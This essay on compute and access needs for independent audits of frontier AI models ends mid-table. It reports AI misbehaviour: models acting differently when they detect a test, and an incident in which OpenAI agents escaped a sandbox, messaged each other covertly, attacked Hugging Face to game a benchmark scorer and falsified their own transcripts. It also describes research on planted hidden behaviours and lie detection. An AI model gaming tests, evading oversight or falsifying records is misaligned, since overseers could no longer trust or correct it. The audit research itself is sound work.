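# Computing Access and the Independent Auditing of Frontier AI Models

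## What an outside evaluator needs to check a claim about a model

In an independent audit of a frontier AI model, people outside the company that built the model check what the company says about it. A frontier model is one whose general capabilities are at or near the highest of its time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes general-purpose systems up to a year behind the best. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind make claims about what their models can do, what they refuse to do and how safely they behave. Governments, customers and insurers rely on those claims but can seldom test them.

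An outside evaluator needs permission to test a model, because the developer usually controls every copy. The evaluator also needs computing time on the specialised processors that run large models, which few universities or charities own in quantity. Most writing on audits concerns permission. Computing tends to appear as one item in a list of what an auditor should have, with much less discussion of who should supply it, how much, or on what terms.

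### What a model consists of

A frontier AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. The developer sets the weights through training, which involves running text through the model, measuring how badly it predicted what came next, and working out which small change to each weight would reduce the error (the list of these changes is called the gradient). After enough repetitions, the model can write, program and plan.

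Inference means running the trained model. The prompt is converted to numbers, which pass through many layers of arithmetic to produce a score, or logit, for each word or word fragment that could come next. The program turns these scores into probabilities, picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The intermediate values are called activations. Unlike the weights, activations change with the prompt, and they can carry information that never reaches the output. Many models also write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the answer.

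Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, which changes the model's weights and so its behaviour. An evaluator might fine-tune a model to find out whether it still has a dangerous ability that its safety training suppresses.

Anyone who holds the weights can do all of this. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from a London defence think tank, distinguishes open models, whose weights anyone may download, from closed models, which outsiders can reach only through a chat product or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). An evaluator needs no permission to examine an open-weight model, so the main difficulty is computing. The developer of a closed-weight model decides what the evaluator may see and, since the weights normally stay where they are,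 whose machines the work runs on.

### One claim, and what checking it takes

Suppose a developer says that its new model does not hide its objectives. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy paper from Apollo Research, which tests models for this behaviour, helps specify what that claim means. It defines deception as covertly pursuing a goal the developer did not want by causing the developer or user to believe something false.

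An evaluator would naturally start by running the model in invented situations where concealment would benefit it, then examining its actions and chain of thought. Outputs vary from run to run, so one run without misbehaviour is weak evidence. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance that n independent runs show no misbehaviour is (1 − p)^n. For a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. Evaluators therefore need computing access for behavioural tests, even before they examine the model's internals.

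More runs do not help, though, if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research describes an experiment with OpenAI that measured its effect on OpenAI's o3 model by editing the model's chain of thought. When the researchers removed passages in which the model speculated about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2 to 24.2 percent. In a separate comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. An evaluator who can only send prompts and read answers cannot run this experiment.

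A model can also be aware that it is being evaluated without saying so in its chain of thought. Anthropic's staff examined the activations of their model Mythos Preview, partly with probes (simple detectors, here built from contrasting sets of prompts). They found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 percent, compared with 0.8 percent for awareness the model put into words. The 6.5 percent figure is an estimate, since probes can misfire. But an outside evaluator with the raw chain of thought would have seen only the awareness the model put into words, and one without it might have seen none.

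*AuditBench* (2026) consists of 56 language models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours and which they trained, by varying methods, not to confess. An automated investigator tried to find the behaviours with different sets of tools. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only send prompts, especially those that used other models to generate varied prompts. This weakens any simple rule that deeper access gives better answers. However, each behaviour had been planted, so there was a known answer to find. It is still unknown whether the same tools would do best on a frontier model with an objective that nobody planted.

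Checking a claim about a model takes access of some depth, a great many queries, the computing to run them, and time. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before release. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators have often had less. According to miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the biosecurity evaluator SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and the UK's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. A short window also means evaluators need more computing at once, because runs that could have been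 spread over a month have to be done in parallel.

An evaluator also needs skilled people, but they can do little without the other requirements, as a case from the summer of 2026 illustrates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how staff of METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating an incident in which internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was an early trial of embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Although OpenAI had agreed to the team's presence, the team could not query the model involved. It also had so many records to review that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

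Finally, an evaluator needs freedom to publish, because otherwise its findings stay with the developer. The same paper on embedded assessments recommends that evaluators keep editorial control of their reports. The developer would have a narrow right to redact sensitive material, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction affects the conclusions.

### Levels of access

The terms for depth of access come from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. White-box access means being able to inspect and change the internals, and grey-box access covers the wide range in between.

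In early 2024, outside testing of closed models was, as far as the public knew, almost entirely black-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argued that such testing could not support a serious audit. There are too many possible inputs to cover, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter. They cannot study a safety filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers on them without fixing the underlying fault. The paper also asked for "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data, code and the results of internal tests.

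*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a reply published within weeks by mathbabe, a working auditor of algorithms, argues that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong and leave the question of why to the engineers who fix it. On this view, if a system consistently passes a good battery of discrimination tests, the auditor need not care how it reasons. That is reasonable for the cases mathbabe has in mind, where an auditor can obtain the full record of how a system treated real people, but a model awaiting release has no such record. A claim that a model has no hidden objectives is also partly a claim about its reasoning, so it is hard to check whether something is wrong without also examining why.

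*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argued that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit, and that its results are certain to reflect how the system would behave in practice. The first claim has held up well, but models' awareness of being evaluated has since weakened the second. The useful question now is which claims about a model require more than black-box access to check.

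*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) turns the loose terms for access into three levels. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Query it, along with earlier versions and versions without safety training; read the chain of thought; switch safety filters on and off | System prompt, broad facts about training data, safety measures and how they perform, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
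| AL2, grey-box | Also fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data, change how it picks words, see the probabilities of its outputs | Also a detailed account of internal test methods, and the settings used when the model runs | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Also read and change activations, use gradients, fine-tune towards any goal the evaluator specifies | Also full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

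They match the levels to three standards in the EU Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They think AL2 was already within developers' reach, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably deal with those that remain. For AL3, by contrast, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

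The boundaries between access levels still vary slightly between papers. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning beyond grey-box access, whereas the January paper includes a basic form of it in that level. A more important difference concerns the weights. Hurel and colleagues, who adopt the three levels, read AL3 as including full access to the weights themselves. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy it. For an auditor, this is nearly as good as having the weights, provided someone supplies machines that the developer owns or has agreed to trust.

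Yet the three things these levels measure do not include computing. An evaluator could formally have AL3 access, with permission to inspect every activation, but only enough processor time for a handful of experiments.

### What an audit can conclude

Testing a model is one part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a qualified party's systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. It should end in assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a given standard. They sort audits of frontier developers into four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence a sceptical outsider can place in the result.

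At AAL-1 (limited assurance), the auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, mainly through the API, and largely accepts the company's statements without checking them. A typical conclusion would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. AAL-2 takes months at least. The auditor gets grey-box access, interviews staff across the company, repeats a sample of the developer's own tests, and confirms that the model under audit is the one customers receive. AAL-3 lasts several years and gives the auditor white-box access to all models and authority to investigate anything, including how the company uses its processors. AAL-4 is continuous verification by several independent teams, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections, and should remain reliable even if the company is trying hard to cheat.

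The cost rises with each level. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a floor for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, it described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible.

These levels mostly grade protection against error and deceit by the company. The claim about hidden objectives can also fail when an honest developer gives auditors full access but is mistaken about its own model. Trust in the company is then of limited help, and the auditor still has to run experiments on the model. AAL-2 does call for work on deliberate underperformance in tests, and AAL-3 for thorough study of the models' internals, both of which require a lot of computing.

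Brundage and colleagues' list of what auditors should have includes enough computing to run evaluations, run them in parallel and repeat them, but it gives no amounts. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that developers provide computing, for instance as API credits, which are prepaid or donated use of a model through its developer's interface. The same paper warns that whoever controls access to a model can in effect veto any scrutiny of it. That warning seems to apply to API credits, since a developer that grants them can also stop granting them.

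### Shared instruments

Researchers in other sciences have long shared instruments that cost far more than one group can pay. A user facility is a scientific installation, such as a large telescope, an X-ray light source or a public supercomputer, that outside researchers can apply for time to use. Demand exceeds the available hours, so researchers write proposals and a panel called the allocation committee ranks them. The successful teams get a fixed amount of time, usually with help from resident staff and under rules about who may use the data and when.

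User facilities exist to ration scarce instruments, which makes them an appealing comparison for AI evaluation. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) likens black-box testing to doing biology without a microscope. But a frontier developer owns the model, decides whether anyone may examine it, and stands to gain or lose by the result. No company owns the star that an astronomer observes, and a chemist generally brings her own crystal to the X-ray source. Which of the facilities' rules could still work for AI evaluators, given these differences?

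## What examining a frontier model costs

Astronomers who apply for telescope time can usually estimate how many hours they need. Allocating computing to AI evaluators in the same way would require similar estimates for each kind of check. These estimates can come partly from a few formulas and partly from what evaluators have actually spent. Some experiments on a model's activations use a few dollars of computing, while a thorough investigation of a single incident may cost over $10 million.

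### The parts of the bill

Kimi K2 is a convenient example because its weights and design are public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2025 and kept the same basic design in later versions such as Kimi K2.5. It has about 1.04 trillion weights, also called parameters, in 61 layers. Between layers, the model represents each token (a word or word fragment) as a list of 7,168 numbers, and the length of this list is called the model's width.

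Nearly every layer of Kimi K2 contains 384 small networks, known as experts. For each token, the model selects eight of them, plus one that it always uses. Only about 32 billion parameters, called the active parameters, are therefore used to process any one token. The other trillion must still be held in memory because the model may use them for the next token.

This work runs on graphics processing units, or GPUs. Nvidia's H100, a common type, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, prices an hour on an H100 at $2.50, and the estimates below use the same rate. An H100 can in theory do nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, but real programs achieve much less, so the estimates assume 400 trillion.

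| Task | Formula | Result for Kimi K2 | What sets the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the model | parameters × bytes per parameter | 1.04 terabytes at one byte each | Memory: 13 H100s, in practice 16 |
| Read a billion tokens | 2 × active parameters × tokens | 6.4 × 10^19 operations | Arithmetic: about 44 GPU-hours, or $110 |
| Save the activations from that reading | tokens × layers × width × bytes per number | 875 terabytes at two bytes each | Storage: about $17,500 a month |
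| Fine-tune every weight | parameters × 16 bytes | 16.6 terabytes | Memory: at least 208 H100s, or $520 an hour |

Moonshot released the weights at about one byte per parameter. Cloud companies generally rent H100s in servers of eight, so an evaluator needs two servers to load the model, which together cost $40 an hour. At two bytes per parameter, a common format for research, it needs four servers, which cost $80 an hour. The hourly price is the same however many questions the evaluator asks the model. Running the smaller setup continuously for the EU Code's 20 business days would cost about $27,000.

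Running the model adds little to this. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, hence the 2 in the formula. The 16 GPUs could process a billion tokens, or several thousand novels' worth of text, in under three hours.

That figure is optimistic, because the formula leaves out most of the work of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. This work grows with the length of the text. Based on Kimi K2's published dimensions, attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else combined once about 26,000 tokens precede the current one. The formula is also less accurate for writing than for reading. GPUs can read many tokens at once, but a model writes its answer one token at a time, and the GPUs spend much of that time fetching weights from memory. This is one reason developers charge more for output. Hugging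 Face lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens.

Even so, some experiments that require many runs are cheap. Suppose an evaluator wants to know which activations cause a model to give a certain answer to a 1,000-token prompt. It could change the activations at one layer and one position, run the model, and repeat this for every other layer and position. That takes 61,000 runs and 61 million tokens, but the arithmetic costs only about $7.

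Saving activations costs much more than computing them. Kimi K2 produces about 870 kilobytes of activations per token, counting only the list of numbers each layer outputs and not the values inside the layer. A billion tokens of text takes up about 4 gigabytes, while their activations take up 875 terabytes. At two cents per gigabyte a month, a typical price for cloud storage, keeping the activations for one month costs about 160 times as much as computing them.

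An evaluator who can run the model again should therefore usually discard the activations and recompute them when needed, or save a single layer, which takes 14 terabytes. But an evaluator with one week of access to a closed model cannot rerun it later, and must either guess which activations will matter or store all of them. So a short access window can make storage expensive even when the computing costs little.

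Fine-tuning needs the most memory. With Adam, the standard optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), each parameter takes 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages of past gradients. For Kimi K2, this fills 208 H100s before counting activations. To leave some spare memory, an evaluator might rent 256, at $640 an hour.

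Yet the fine-tuning itself would take very little computation on those GPUs. Training takes about 6 × active parameters × tokens operations, because computing the gradients takes about twice as much arithmetic as running the model. For a fine-tuning set of 10 million tokens, this comes to 80 minutes on one GPU, or about $3. The real job would take longer because of the time spent loading the model and passing data between hundreds of GPUs. The difficulty for a small evaluator is getting 256 connected GPUs at all, even for an afternoon.

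Auditors can use less memory by freezing the original weights and training only a small add-on, called an adapter. An adapter with 1 percent as many parameters as Kimi K2 needs about 170 gigabytes on top of the weights, so training fits on the four servers that hold the model at two bytes per parameter. This is probably good enough for many tests. It is less convincing for testing a claim that nobody could restore a dangerous ability by further training, since an attacker with more hardware might train all the weights.

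### Tools for interpreting activations

Once an evaluator has activations, it needs a way to interpret them. The simplest kind of probe is nearly free. For one layer of Kimi K2, it consists of 7,169 numbers, and an ordinary laptop could train it. But a probe can detect only what the evaluator has already thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rebuild a model's activations by combining only a few patterns at a time, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or an intention, which would let them find things they did not know to look for.

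*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest sparse autoencoders, which had 16 million features and which OpenAI researchers trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens. The same formulas give a rough estimate of the cost of an autoencoder that size for one layer of Kimi K2. It would have about 230 billion parameters, seven times as many as Kimi K2 uses on a token. Running Kimi K2 over 40 billion tokens would cost about $4,400. Training the autoencoder would cost about $96,000 by the ordinary formula, or as little as $16,000 if the program could skip all the work on inactive features. Covering all 61 layers would cost between about $1 million and $6 million.

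The reported costs of real projects are consistent with this. For *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google DeepMind trained more than 400 sparse autoencoders on its Gemma 2 models, which are tiny by frontier standards, at 2 to 27 billion parameters. The work took over 20 percent of the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, or about $110,000 at the rates assumed here. Google DeepMind also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, which would cost about $450,000 a month to keep in commercial cloud storage.

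Prompt-only tools did best in *AuditBench*, so it is unclear whether an auditor should spend money on training an autoencoder. An autoencoder also fits only one set of weights. If a developer changes the model a week before release, the evaluator may have to retrain the autoencoder, or at least check that it still works. The developer is better placed to train one, since it has the model for months and can spread the cost over many uses. But if the developer trains it, the outside evaluator would need a way to check the autoencoder as well as the model.

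### Agents and repeated runs

Many of the most important claims concern agents, which are models that take actions through software tools over many steps. A simple agent sends the model its whole history at every step. If each step adds s tokens, then n steps require about s × n(n + 1)/2 input tokens in total. An agent that takes 100 steps of 2,000 tokens each produces a 200,000-token transcript, but the model processes about 10 million input tokens along the way.

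At Claude Opus 4.1's list price, the input for that one run would cost about $150. Developers reduce this through caching, keeping the results of earlier processing and charging less for text the model has already seen. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the same run costs under $20. But caching takes memory. For Kimi K2, the cache for a 100,000-token history takes about 7 gigabytes, so the two servers that hold the model have room for at most 34 agents with histories that long at once, and running more requires more servers.

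Hugging Face collected figures on what such tests cost. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at tasks, or less than $2 an attempt, across nine models and nine benchmarks. Costs varied widely, and one run through GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, cost anywhere from $7.80 to $2,829.

Much of the variation in cost comes from the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. A separate $22,000 study found that costs on identical tasks differed by a factor of 33 between agent configurations. Spending more did not reliably produce better results. On one set of web tasks, one agent cost $1,577 to test and solved 40 percent, while another cost $171 and solved 42 percent. A poor scaffold can make a model look safer than it is, so an auditor checking that a model lacks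 some dangerous ability has to try several, and the price of each is a poor indicator of its quality.

Some tests also require the agent to train models, which adds the cost of GPU time. In PaperBench, an agent must try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch, and one full run costs about $9,500. Most of that is for the agent's use of a model, at roughly $400 per paper, and another $1,320 is for using a model to grade the results. METR has tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models worked on it independently with a budget of up to $10,000 in compute.

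These prices are for running each test once, which is not enough, because an agent can solve 60 percent of a benchmark's tasks on a single run but only 25 percent consistently across eight runs. Running every test eight times would raise the cost of the leaderboard from $40,000 to about $320,000, and the cost of PaperBench to more than $75,000 for a single agent.

An audit for rare misbehaviour needs far more than eight runs. To be fairly sure of catching a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, an auditor needs 3,000. Those would cost about $5,500 at the leaderboard's average price, or about $1.4 million if each run were as long as an attempt at one PaperBench paper. Developers increasingly sell their models on their ability to do long, independent work, so the claims that most need checking are also expensive to check.

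Researchers have found ways to run older, fixed-question benchmarks with much less computing. For one large suite, they cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. For agent benchmarks, the best reported reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, and there is no general method for tests that involve training. These methods are also of limited use in an audit, because they drop questions that do little to separate one model from another, and an auditor looking for a rare failure does not know which case will produce it.

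Sharing results would save money without this drawback. Developers, academics and auditors often run the same tests on the same models and publish only a final score. If they published the full record of each run in a common format, as Hugging Face recommends, later evaluators could spend their budgets on new tests. An independent evaluator would still want to repeat some of the developer's runs, since checking them is part of its job.

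### The August 2026 investigation at OpenAI

The best public figures for a whole investigation come from the Hugging Face incident. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether they can exploit known software flaws. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked.

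OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. They described the work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI asked them back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had assembled the data and to run more experiments, and on 15 and 16 August to study a fuller set of transcripts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their published analysis runs to 91 pages and that OpenAI's own account, which the team did not see in advance, runs to 37.

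The team had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, all about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The agreement left out earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI gave the team the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought.

The AI agents that read most of this material for the team made mistakes, and the transcripts were not fully reliable either. In about 7 percent of the transcripts the team evaluated, the agent had falsified part of its own record so that it appeared to have run a different command from the real one. The falsification was small in scale, but it meant that it was not always safe to believe a transcript after reading it once.

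The team estimated that it used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR took no payment. OpenAI also gave the team unusually high rate limits, which cap how much a customer may send to a model each minute.

The cost of searching transcripts is the number of transcripts × tokens in each × price per token × number of passes. OpenAI redacted some of the figures for transcript length. If the transcripts averaged a million tokens and the model reading them cost $5 per million, one pass through all 1,300 would cost $6,500, and $400,000 would pay for about 60 passes. Seven questions, two rounds of additional data and checking the work of unreliable readers could easily use those up. The experiments also used some of the credits.

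The team's largest problem was a lack of access, which more credits would not have solved. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and the team could not query it. Redwood Research estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity. The investigators could read what the internal model had written, but they could not put it back in the same situation, change one detail and see whether it joined the attack again. They might have learned more about why the agents acted as they did from a few thousand dollars' worth of such runs than from another hundred thousand dollars of reading.

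### What a fuller investigation would need

In a proposal dated 14 October 2026, METR reportedly estimated that a rigorous two-month investigation would cost more than $10 million. That is about a seventh of the roughly $71 million in commitments METR raised over the six months to August 2026, an unusually successful fundraising round.

The proposal also reportedly allows for searching at about 400 million input tokens a minute. The team in August saw only 1,300 transcripts, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so a full search would cover far more text. Suppose there were 30,000 transcripts of a million tokens each. At 400 million tokens a minute, an investigator could search them all in 75 minutes, look at the results and try a better question the same day. At 10 million a minute, one search would take 50 hours, and the investigator could make fewer than 30 in two months.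 At $5 per million tokens, each search would cost $150,000 at either speed.

A model the size of Kimi K2 would need more than 1,000 H100s to read at that rate, even on the optimistic assumptions above. An investigator might need them for only an hour or two at a time, with long gaps for thinking, so renting them for the whole two months would be wasteful. This kind of work suits a large pool of processors that many people share, and the developer already has such a pool.

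The three investigators' $400,000 of AI use over six days works out to about $22,000 per person per day. That is about nine times the $2,400 a day, at list prices, that OpenAI reported for its median researcher in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). The investigators probably also worked between visits, however. If all three worked every day from 29 July to 16 August, the figure falls to about $7,000, still nearly three times the median. OpenAI's heaviest users presumably spend far more than its median researcher. An outside investigator with a deadline and a mass of unfamiliar records seems to need as much computing as a heavy internal user, at least in bursts.

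### List price and actual cost

Both figures in that comparison are list prices, and the cost to the developer can be much lower. Moonshot launched Kimi K2 at 60 cents per million input tokens, while the computation for a million tokens costs about 11 cents at the rental rate used here. The true gap is smaller, because the 11 cents leaves out idle machines, long texts and staff. But if OpenAI's costs were the same fraction of its prices, the $400,000 in credits would have cost it about $75,000 to provide.

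The dollar value of usage credits can differ greatly from what an auditor pays for them. Earlier in 2026, an attacker stole one of METR's API keys and ran up usage on publicly available models for three weeks. METR (2026) valued this usage at about $600,000, one and a half times the cost of the whole investigation at OpenAI, and an average of almost $29,000 a day. The developer had given METR the credits for free. METR overlooked the theft partly because its own evaluations use so many tokens and produce so many odd errors that heavy use did not stand out.

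The developer's cost also depends on how busy its processors are. If some would otherwise stand idle, an evaluator's work costs little more than the electricity. If customers or the developer's own researchers are waiting to use them, the evaluator's work displaces theirs, and the list price may be closer to the true cost. A developer is most likely to be short of processors just before it releases a new model, which is also when evaluators most need them.

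The list price is largely notional unless the evaluator has to pay it. Public supercomputing centers avoid this ambiguity by allocating processor-hours instead of money. Anyone can use the formulas above to convert tokens into GPU-hours for an open-weight model. The same conversion for a closed model requires its number of active parameters, which the leading developers generally keep secret, so an outside committee could not tell how much computing a grant of API credits represented.

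## How far computing can replace access to a model's internals

More computing would help auditors only if a lack of it is limiting them. At OpenAI in August 2026, investigators had $400,000 in credits but still could not query the model behind most of the attack, so computing was not their main limit. Developers are reluctant to open their models' internals, citing trade secrets and privacy, so it would be convenient if auditors could make up for this with more queries or more analysis.

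Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far computing can replace access. They set up three small audits and varied the auditor's access, data and computing together, whereas earlier research had mostly varied one at a time. More queries helped a lot in an audit for bias, but in an audit for falsified answers, an auditor who saw only the answers did no better than chance, no matter how many there were.

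### Measuring the trade

Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a probe, in this case a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor may see and estimates what the auditor wants to know. Their framework has seven steps:

1. Choose the property of the model that the auditor wants to measure, written ψ.
2. Choose a score for how well the auditor does, such as the average error of its estimates.
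3. Design a probe h that turns the available information S into an estimate h(S), and train it on examples where ψ is known.
4. List the resources an auditor might have, and choose several amounts of each. One combination of amounts is r = (r₁, …, rₖ).
5. Train and test a probe at every combination.
6. Repeat this with other probe designs, and keep the best score at each combination, P(r).
7. Draw level curves, which connect the combinations that have the same P(r).

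A level curve joins the combinations of queries and access that give an audit the same score. If an auditor can reach that score with either many queries and little access or few queries and more access, the two resources are fungible, meaning that the auditor can trade one for the other. If the curve runs parallel to one resource's axis, adding more of that resource doesn't improve the score.

The three audits use the same three resources: access, data and compute. Access starts with the model's answer alone, then adds the scores or probabilities behind it, then activations one layer at a time, starting nearest the output. Data is the number of queries. Compute, unusually, is the number of parameters in the probe, which has little to do with GPU-hours.

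An auditor in the field could not use this framework, because step 5 requires every level of access and step 3 requires knowing the right answers. Researchers can run it on models they fully control and then advise auditors on what to ask for.

### Fairness gaps

In the first audit, the probe had to estimate a model's demographic parity gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

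Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

A lending model that approves 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other has a gap of 0.15 in approval rates. Each model gives the probes only one gap to learn from, so the researchers trained 1,650 classifiers, each with five inputs and fewer than 900 parameters, on synthetic data. To produce a wide range of gaps, they added α × gap² to the quantity that training minimises, which penalised the gap when α was positive and rewarded it when α was negative. They trained the probes on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested them on 253 others.

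The probe saw between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, along with the model's responses. The score was the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the estimated and true gaps. For probes of 10,000 parameters or more, additional queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them has all the information there is about the gap.

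The benefit of a larger probe is partly an artefact of the design. With 100 queries, the probe's input is 5,450 numbers long, because it includes a distance between every pair of queries. A probe with a budget of 2,000 parameters can then have only one neuron per layer, so its poor performance is unsurprising.

An auditor could skip the probe and subtract one group's average from the other's. If half the queries go to each group, the average error is at most about 0.8/√n for n queries, which is 0.08 for 100 queries and 0.01 for 6,400. An auditor with no access to the internals can therefore measure a gap like this one as precisely as its query budget allows.

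Other questions about bias may still require access to a model's internals. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test that steers language models by adding a chosen pattern to their activations to strengthen or weaken a concept. This test often showed substantial bias where an ordinary black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, showed little. A different black-box test then confirmed that the risk was real. The evidence could therefore be obtained without access to the internals, but the first black-box test missed it, and running that test more times would presumably not have helped.

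### Manipulated answers

The second audit tested whether a probe could detect cheating. The auditor asks how the model treats input x, and a dishonest developer returns the model's real response to a different input. The probe takes x and the returned response and predicts whether they match.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more classifiers of the same size for this. For each query, the substitute had to get the opposite prediction, be as close to x as possible, and have a similar logit, so that the model seemed about equally confident. They trained the probe on up to 1,400 queries per model, with one honest and one manipulated response to each.

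The score here is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen manipulated response than to a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

When the probe's only input was the yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 for every number of queries and every probe size. On average over those settings, adding the logit raised it by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer added 0.05, probably because it is closest to the input and preserves details that are lost in later layers. With all these inputs, the average AUROC was still only about 0.69, though this includes probes trained on a single query per model, which had little chance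 of doing well. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data hardly helped, and probe size rarely mattered.

An auditor who sees only a yes or no from a model cannot detect a substitution without knowing the model well enough to predict its answer, because either answer could be right for almost any input. More computing does not solve this problem.

How much access the auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer chooses substitutes. In an earlier version of the experiment, the researchers substituted the nearest input with the opposite prediction and did not match the confidence. These substitutes tended to lie close to the model's decision boundary, where logits are near zero, and the auditor could detect them almost perfectly from the logit alone.

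In the experiment, the probe received the substitute's genuine activations. But if the activations come from a developer who is willing to swap answers, they might be invented too. Goyal and colleagues point out that many layers are harder to fake than one answer, but that catching a fake would require a more sophisticated probe and consistency checks across many samples. In that case, deeper access would increase the auditor's need for computing.

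These access levels include activations but not weights. An auditor that could run the weights on a machine it trusted would not need a probe, because it could send the query itself and compare the answers.

### Lies in four language models

The third audit is closest to the claims frontier developers make. The probe had to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie. The researchers used four open-weight models: Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (27 billion), Llama 3.3 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion).

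The replies came from Liars' Bench, a public collection of honest and dishonest replies. Hidden instructions first tell the model either to be truthful or to deceive, and a user then asks whether a simple statement is true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city. In one case, Llama replied that Bishkek was a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. A false reply counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and normally answered that question correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions. The researchers used different statements for training and testing.

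As access increased, the probe received eight numbers summarizing the probabilities of the words in the reply, and then activations from six depths in the model. The first hidden layer it received was 97 percent of the way through the model, near the output. The table gives the average AUROC over 64 runs for the largest probe, which had one block per level of access and 30,000 parameters in each block.

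| Model | 100 transcripts, text only | 3,000 transcripts, text and probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, all six layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.614 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 | 0.989 |
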